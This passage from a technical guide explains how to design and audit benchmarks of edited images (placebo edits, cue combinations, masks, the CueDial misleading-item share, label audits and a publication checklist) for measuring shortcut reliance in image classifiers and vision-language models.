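The result is different for a classifier that recognises a hospital from either of two marks. Suppose its score is 3 if at least one mark is present and −3 if both are missing. Removing either mark alone leaves the score at 3, while removing both lowers it to −3, so the interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 − 3 = −6. Only the combined edit reveals this shortcut, so combined edits are still necessary when measuring scores.

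Each additional cue doubles the number of combinations. A tester can start with a smaller set, made up of the original image, versions with each cue reversed alone, and a version with all the cues reversed together. The tester uses the single edits to predict each image's score with all the cues reversed, then compares the prediction with the actual score. If they differ by more than the placebo edits can explain, the tester adds versions with each pair of cues reversed.

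| Cues | All combinations | Original, single edits and all reversed | The same plus all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 256 | 10 | 38 |

Alavi's cat-and-dog results support using this shorter design instead of the full one, but they come from one type of network and from cues planted independently of each other. Real cues often occur together, as calipers and text do on a scan, and a model may have learned to treat them as one. Testing such pairs together from the start is safer. Agreement on the version with all cues reversed doesn't rule out interactions, because two interactions in opposite directions can cancel out.

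When a model returns an answer but no score, the tester learns little from single edits and can learn more by using the available runs on versions with several cues reversed. For four cues, a good choice is the eight versions with an even number of cues reversed: the original, the six with two reversed, and the one with all four reversed. Each cue is reversed in half of these versions, and in both halves every other cue is reversed half the time, so comparing accuracy between the halves gives that cue's average effect.

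## Building edited images into a benchmark

A hospital that tests its own classifier can check every edit and redo the bad ones. Benchmark users usually see only the images and a score, so the builders have to settle the design in advance and show that the edits work. Most of their design choices trade precision against realism or cost.

### Composed images or edited photographs

A composed image is a stack of layers, such as a background, a car and a watermark. The builder can swap one layer without changing the others, which makes it easy to produce every combination of cues. Alavi composed the cat-and-dog and bird pictures in *Peel, Don't Whack* this way, which also made it possible to add faulty edits at a known rate. The drawback is that composed images can be unrealistic. A car pasted onto a forest road may have the wrong lighting or scale, and a model may treat it differently from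 a car in a photograph.

Edited photographs keep the clutter and lighting of real scenes, but the edits are less exact. Alavi used both kinds to train models to ignore shortcuts. Training with generated edits beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than training with exact edits. This result concerns training, but a test that uses the same imperfect edits would probably be somewhat less precise too.

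In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi built COVAR, a large benchmark of edited photographs, to study how much CLIP models rely on backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, a generative editor, to place each object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 images. They then made 11 more variants of each image, with changes such as a smaller object or a new viewpoint, for a total of 396,000.

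One CLIP model was on average 23.8 percentage points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Its accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (a river bird).

The drop in accuracy can reflect more than reliance on the background, because the edited copies differ from the originals in more than the type of background. A placebo edit, which replaces the background with another of the same type, would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself. A new background can also contain a correct answer. "Studio couch" is one of the labels, so a model that gives this answer for a zebra in a living room may be naming a couch that is in the image.

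A builder can check a benchmark's digital edits by making some of the same changes physically and photographing them. The sticker collection SCAM, which Mohammad and Younis use, has three versions of each photograph: with a handwritten sticker, without it, and with the same word pasted in digitally. If the real and pasted words have similar effects on a model, the digital edits are probably a fair substitute. Composed images are better for studying how cues combine, while edited photographs are better for estimating how a model behaves in use.

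### Cues named by experts or mined from data

An expert who names a cue can also explain why it is peripheral, as a sonographer can for the calipers in an ultrasound image. But experts can only name cues they have noticed, and naming them one by one is slow when a benchmark covers hundreds of objects.

Mohammad and Younis mined the surroundings of objects from the labels of existing photograph collections. For each object x, they ranked every other object y by pointwise mutual information:

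$$\text{PMI}(x,y) = \ln\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

If keyboards and computer mice each appear in 2% of photographs and both appear in 1%, they occur together 0.01/(0.02 × 0.02) = 25 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is ln 25 ≈ 3.2. The five objects with the highest PMI with x are its "partners". A question about an absent object counts as misleading if at least two of that object's partners are in the picture.

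Mining scales well, but it can't find a watermark that nobody labelled, and it doesn't show that any model uses the cue. All 21 models in one comparison correctly answered about 70% of the misleading questions from COCO and 31% of those from OpenImages, another large collection.

A benchmark builder can instead search for images that fool particular models, as in the web collection DASH-B. The resulting questions are hard, but they partly measure the weaknesses of the models used in the search. A sensible compromise is to find candidates this way and have an expert decide which are peripheral.

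### Masks drawn by hand or found automatically

In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) published masks of the artefacts in the ISIC 2019 skin photographs, a standard collection for training melanoma detectors. Annotators painted over each ink mark in an image editor. For dark corners, the team fitted a circle around the unshadowed part of the picture. For hair and rulers, a network called ChimeraNet drew the masks and people corrected them where necessary.

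Afterwards, three reviewers inspected the ink masks and two inspected the dark-corner masks. The paper describes no such audit for the hair and ruler masks. In an earlier evaluation, ChimeraNet labelled 98.23% of pixels correctly but had a Jaccard index (the area shared by the predicted and true masks, divided by the area covered by either) of only 0.65. Pixel accuracy is misleading for thin marks because if hair covers 3% of a picture, an empty mask is still 97% accurate.

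Anyone who wants to erase only the rulers also has to separate them from the hair, since both are in the same mask file.

Automatic masks are more reliable for large, familiar objects. The supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* compares the masks from its segmentation tool with existing masks for 12,419 ImageNet photographs and reports an average overlap of 0.93 on the same 0-to-1 scale as the Jaccard index.

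| | COVAR | ISIC 2019 artefact masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 1,650 everyday photographs | 25,331 skin photographs |
| Edited images | 396,000 | None |
| Peripheral cues | Background | Dark corners (9,187 images), rulers (3,445), ink (621), hair |
| Masks | Automatic | By hand for ink and dark corners; automatic with corrections for hair and rulers |
| Human check | 41 people rated how well the edits preserved the object, 4.86 out of 5 on average | Reviewers audited the ink and dark-corner masks |

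With the ISIC masks, users have to edit the images themselves before they can test a model for shortcuts. This lets them try several fills and shift the same masks to make placebo edits. COVAR's images are already edited, so users can run a model immediately, but they have to accept the edits as they are.

### One edited version or several

A benchmark with one edited version of each picture has independent items, but a wrong answer could mean either that the edit was hard or that the whole picture was. Using several versions of the same picture makes it possible to tell which.

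*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) contains 1,776 edits of 80 generated scenes, or about 22 per scene. Each edit changes one thing, such as the colour of a tin, and the model has to match the two pictures with two captions. Of the variation in how often models succeeded, 94.7% was between edits of the same scene. A benchmark with one edit per scene can't separate this variation from differences between scenes.

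Extra edited versions of a picture add less information than extra pictures. When Delisle and Perona calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole scenes instead of individual edits, the intervals became 27% to 71% wider. Benchmark builders should therefore report the number of source pictures and keep all versions of a picture in the same split, public or hidden.

The builder also needs to plan for failed edits. Delisle and Perona discarded 22.4% of their attempted edits overall, and 41% of those that added or removed an object. Removing an object is one of the most common edits in shortcut tests.

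### CueDial and the share of misleading items

If the cue misleads as rarely as it does in ordinary collections, a benchmark contains few informative items. In the test sets that Mohammad and Younis built from questions about random objects, the surroundings were misleading in 2.2% of cases. At that rate, a test of 200 questions has about four misleading ones. Making half the items misleading solves this but produces an error rate that few users would see.

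CueDial (2026), their benchmark for vision-language models, avoids the choice by varying the share. It has eight families of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Four test the surroundings, using different photograph collections. The other four test text. Two of these use sentences pasted onto different sets of images, one uses real stickers, and one uses digital stickers.

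Each family draws its questions from three pools. For surroundings, the pools are:

- **C, misleading:** the object is absent but its partners are present, so the answer is no although the scene suggests yes.
- **N, neutral:** the object is absent and unrelated to the scene, so the answer is also no.
- **O, opposite answer:** the object is present, so the answer is yes.

A test set of n questions takes n/2 from O, dn from C and the remaining (1/2 − d)n from N, where d runs from 0 to 0.5. If e_O, e_N and e_C are a model's error rates on the pools, its expected error is

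$$E(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}e_O + \tfrac{1}{2}e_N + d\,(e_C - e_N)$$

This is the average of the three error rates, weighted by the pools' shares. It is a straight line in d for any model, because raising d only replaces neutral questions with misleading ones. The slope, e_C − e_N, resembles the reliance formula for edited images. But for surroundings, the two pools contain different objects and photographs, so some of the slope may reflect a difference in how hard their questions are.

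Suppose model A is wrong on 4% of questions in O and N but 44% in C, and model B is wrong on 8% in every pool. At d = 0, A's error is 4% and B's is 8%. They tie at 8% when d = 0.1, and at d = 0.5, A is wrong on 24% and B still on 8%. Each model's error is a straight line in d, and two such lines cross at most once, so users who know roughly how often the cue misleads in their own work can see which model suits them.

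The correct answer is "yes" for half of the questions at every value of d. If the builder had replaced questions about present objects with misleading ones, "no" would have been the correct answer more often as d increased, and a model that tends to say "no" would have looked resistant to the cue.

For each family, Mohammad and Younis drew 30 test sets at each of 11 values of d and used them to compare methods of choosing a model from 30 candidates. A method's regret is the error of the model it chooses minus the error of the best candidate. The table gives the average regret, in percentage points, at the value of d where each method did worst. The middle method adds reliance, multiplied by the share of misleading questions, to ordinary error.

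| Family | Lowest ordinary error | Ordinary error plus reliance | Highest average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings, COCO | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Surroundings, LVIS | 8.8 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Surroundings, OpenImages | 9.6 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Surroundings, Objects365 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Pasted sentences, AMBER | 16.7 | 1.3 | 31.5 |
| Pasted sentences, COCO | 25.9 | 2.7 | 43.4 |
| Real stickers | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
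| Digital stickers | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

A model's confidence is a good guide for some kinds of scene but a very poor one when a pasted sentence says a visible object isn't there, because misled models remain confident. None of the three methods is best in every case. The middle method had an advantage on surroundings because the researchers gave it the true share of misleading questions.

### Auditing labels and hiding part of the test

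A photograph may contain an object that nobody labelled. If the recorded answer is "no", a model that correctly answers "yes" appears to have relied on the surroundings. If 10% of the misleading questions have wrong labels, even a perfect model would have a measured error rate of 10% on them.

Mohammad and Younis therefore cleaned up CueDial with their label audit, in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked suspicious questions, which nearly every model got wrong, and a random sample. The auditor saw neither the labels nor the models' answers. They removed 722 suspicious questions whose recorded answers it judged wrong, 107 it found unclear, and 6 errors from the random sample, which left 32,621 of the original 33,456 questions. A person checked a sample of the auditor's decisions and could decide 35 of the flagged errors, of which 32 were real.

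The audit changed the error rates far more than it changed the gap between the two models. On misleading OpenImages questions, removing the flagged items lowered the error rate from 18.4% to 9.1% for the model chosen with the help of reliance, and from 31.2% to 21.4% for the model with the lowest ordinary error. The gap therefore narrowed only from 12.8 to 12.3 percentage points. However, the audit mostly covered questions the models had got wrong, so wrong labels that match the models' answers are still in the benchmark.

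CueDial also hides the labels for 30% of its questions and, on request, evaluates methods on those questions. This shows whether a result depends on the public questions. For the sentences pasted on AMBER images, choosing by confidence had a regret of 31.5 points on the public questions but only 5.1 on the hidden ones, while the method that uses reliance stayed below 3 on both. Because the photographs come from public collections, hiding the labels probably protects better against unintended tuning than against deliberate cheating.

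### What to check in each item

**The correct answer still holds.** To check this, someone has to answer the question from the edited image without seeing the intended answer. When a picture has several versions, it also helps to check them together. *DreamRealm* (2026) edited photographs so that a different answer became correct in each version. Annotators first checked every image against its own answer, then checked that none of the other versions' answers also fitted it. For example, if one version shows a dog and another shows two dogs, the answer "at least one dog" fits both.

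A benchmark should show that people, or clinicians in the case of medical scans, can still answer questions about the edited images. Otherwise, its hardest items may just be the worst edits. *CounterCount* (2026), which tests counting in pictures with unexpected numbers of things, reports that people chose the right answer 97.5% of the time. Models averaged 53.8%, even when warned that some images were altered.

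Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, give a good example of a fixed rule. They removed one essential part from an object in a photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, to make 452 pairs of original and edited images. Three annotators saw all the images in random order without knowing which ones the researchers had edited. They answered the same question as the models and rated visible editing flaws from 1 to 5. An item went back for re-editing if at least two of them:

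- still reported the part in the edited image
- rated the edited image's flaws at 4 or 5
- reported the part missing from the original

This happened to 21 items. In the final set, the annotators correctly reported that the part was missing in 97.6% of their answers on edited images, while nine current models did so on 40% to 70% of the edited images. The human figure is slightly inflated because the same answers were used to determine which items to keep, so new annotators would provide a fairer comparison.

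Annotators who have seen the original image may also remember what it showed when they look at an edited version. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) deals with this by dividing the original and its N edited versions among N + 1 separate sets of images and giving each person one set, so nobody sees the same scene twice.

Edited images should not be distinguishable from the originals by their file properties. Generative editors often return an image at a different size. In one pair used by Luo and colleagues, the original measured 450 by 450 pixels and the edited copy 1,024 by 1,024. They converted all images to the same colour format, shrank any longer than 1,600 pixels and saved them all at the same JPEG quality. This removes differences in format, but that pair would still differ in size because both images are under the limit. It is safer to give both copies the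 same dimensions as well.

Even then, the pixels may contain traces of the editor. The annotators rated the edited images' flaws at 2.8 on average and the originals' at 1.4. A probe of one model's internal states could tell edited images from originals with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.94, but Luo and colleagues point out that it may have detected the editing rather than the missing part. The builder can check for this by training a small classifier to separate originals from placebo edits. If it succeeds, the editor leaves traces unrelated to the cue.

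An edit can disappear when a model resizes the image. The CLIP models that Agarwal and colleagues tested shrink each image to between 224 and 512 pixels across. At those sizes, a caliper line 3 pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel scan shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.5 pixels, which may be too faint to affect the answer. Some models also crop images to a square, which can cut off a mark near the edge. The builder should apply each model's own preprocessing to both the original and the edited image, then check that the difference is still visible.

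Resizing can also damage the core cue. COVAR makes objects smaller by extending the scene around them by a factor of up to eight. If that factor applies to width, an object that originally filled a 224-pixel input ends up 28 pixels wide. That is narrower than one patch for a model with 32-pixel patches, so errors on such images may come more from lost detail than from the background.

### Why one averaged score hides reliance

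The error rate at d = 0.1 is not enough to distinguish models A and B from the CueDial example. Both have an error rate of 8%, although A's errors rise steeply when the cue misleads and B's don't rise.

Averaging accuracy over originals and edited copies hides the gap between them. In the results of Luo and colleagues, MiMo v2.6 Pro was right on 96.2% of the originals and 39.6% of the edited images, but its average accuracy of 67.9% suggests a mediocre model.

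Accuracy on edited images can mislead on its own, because a model can be wrong in several ways. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which tests whether models notice unexpected changes, sorts answers into correct answers, wrong answers that fit what the model would normally expect, and other wrong answers. If most of the wrong answers fit the expectation, that suggests a shortcut, while a wide mix suggests a bad edit.

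Agarwal and colleagues tried to separate the causes in COVAR. They hid groups of similar patches inside the model to map which areas its answer depended on, and counted an error as background-driven if the map overlapped mainly with the background. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, a new viewpoint and a smaller object lowered accuracy to almost the same level:

| Variant | Accuracy | Share of errors driven by the background |
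|---|---|---|
| New background | 52.2% | 15.6% |
| New background and viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| New background and smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% |

The maps suggest that the background matters more when the object is small, although the two lower rows look like the same problem by accuracy alone. But some of that difference may come from the method, because a small object leaves more background for any map to overlap.

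The hospital's caliper benchmark would likewise report separate error rates for diseased and healthy scans, each in the original, placebo and edited versions. If it also tests text labels, it should report results for the labels alone and for both cues together.

### What to publish, and where metadata help

The pairs of original and edited images are the most useful thing to publish, since others can then inspect the edits and test new models on them. The editing code alone isn't enough when the editor is a commercial model that may change or disappear. If a licence forbids copying the images, the builder can release identifiers, download scripts and the code that recreates the edits, as Mohammad and Younis did for CueDial. Masks are worth releasing separately because they let others try a different fill.

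The release should also include placebo versions of the images. Otherwise, every user has to invent a control, and the results won't be comparable. *Inference Dynamics* describes a suitable placebo, made by running the same editing process on the same region but keeping the cue.

Publishing each model's answer to every item takes little space and lets readers recalculate the results in other ways. CueDial includes the answers of all 40 models it tested, so readers can try a new method of choosing models without running them again. Readers can use the model answers from Luo and colleagues to find the 73 edited images that all nine models got wrong and look at those first. A version number also matters because corrections to labels or images change the scores.

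Metadata are still useful for choosing images and reporting how common a cue is. A benchmark builder can use them to pick equal numbers of diseased and healthy scans from each hospital, and can use the ISIC masks to count how often ink or rulers appear with each diagnosis.

Prevalence figures should count how often the cue misleads, not just how often it is present. In the ordinary test sets that Mohammad and Younis examined, 32% of the questions came with an image containing text, but there was never text denying that the object in question was present.

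### A checklist for published shortcut tests

Questions 1 to 6 are about whether the test shows reliance at all, and the others are about how precise the result is and where it applies.

1. **Is the cue peripheral?** The paper should name it and explain why it shouldn't decide the answer.
2. **Is there a suitable control?** Look for a placebo that uses the same operation on a similar area, or a matched control for added cues. A slight blur is not enough.
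3. **Is the recorded answer right for the edited image?** People who didn't know the intended answer should have checked every item or a random sample.
4. **Can people still answer?** For medical images, look for clinicians' results on the edited copies.
5. **Could the model recognise the edit itself?** Originals and edited copies should have the same size, format and compression.
6. **Does the edit reach the model?** The change should be visible at the model's input size.
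7. **Did the researchers choose the items fairly?** They should have rejected bad edits before seeing the tested model's answers, and reported how many they rejected.
8. **Are the results separate for each cue and class?** An overall accuracy figure can hide errors in opposite directions.
9. **Did the researchers test cues together?** A model may switch to a second cue when only the first one changes.
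10. **How many source images are there?** Confidence intervals should treat several versions of one picture, or several scans of one patient, as a group.
11. **How often does the cue mislead, in the benchmark and in ordinary use?** Without both figures, the error rate says little about practical risk.
12. **Can others repeat the test?** They need the image pairs or the means to recreate them, the masks, the placebo versions and the answers to each item.
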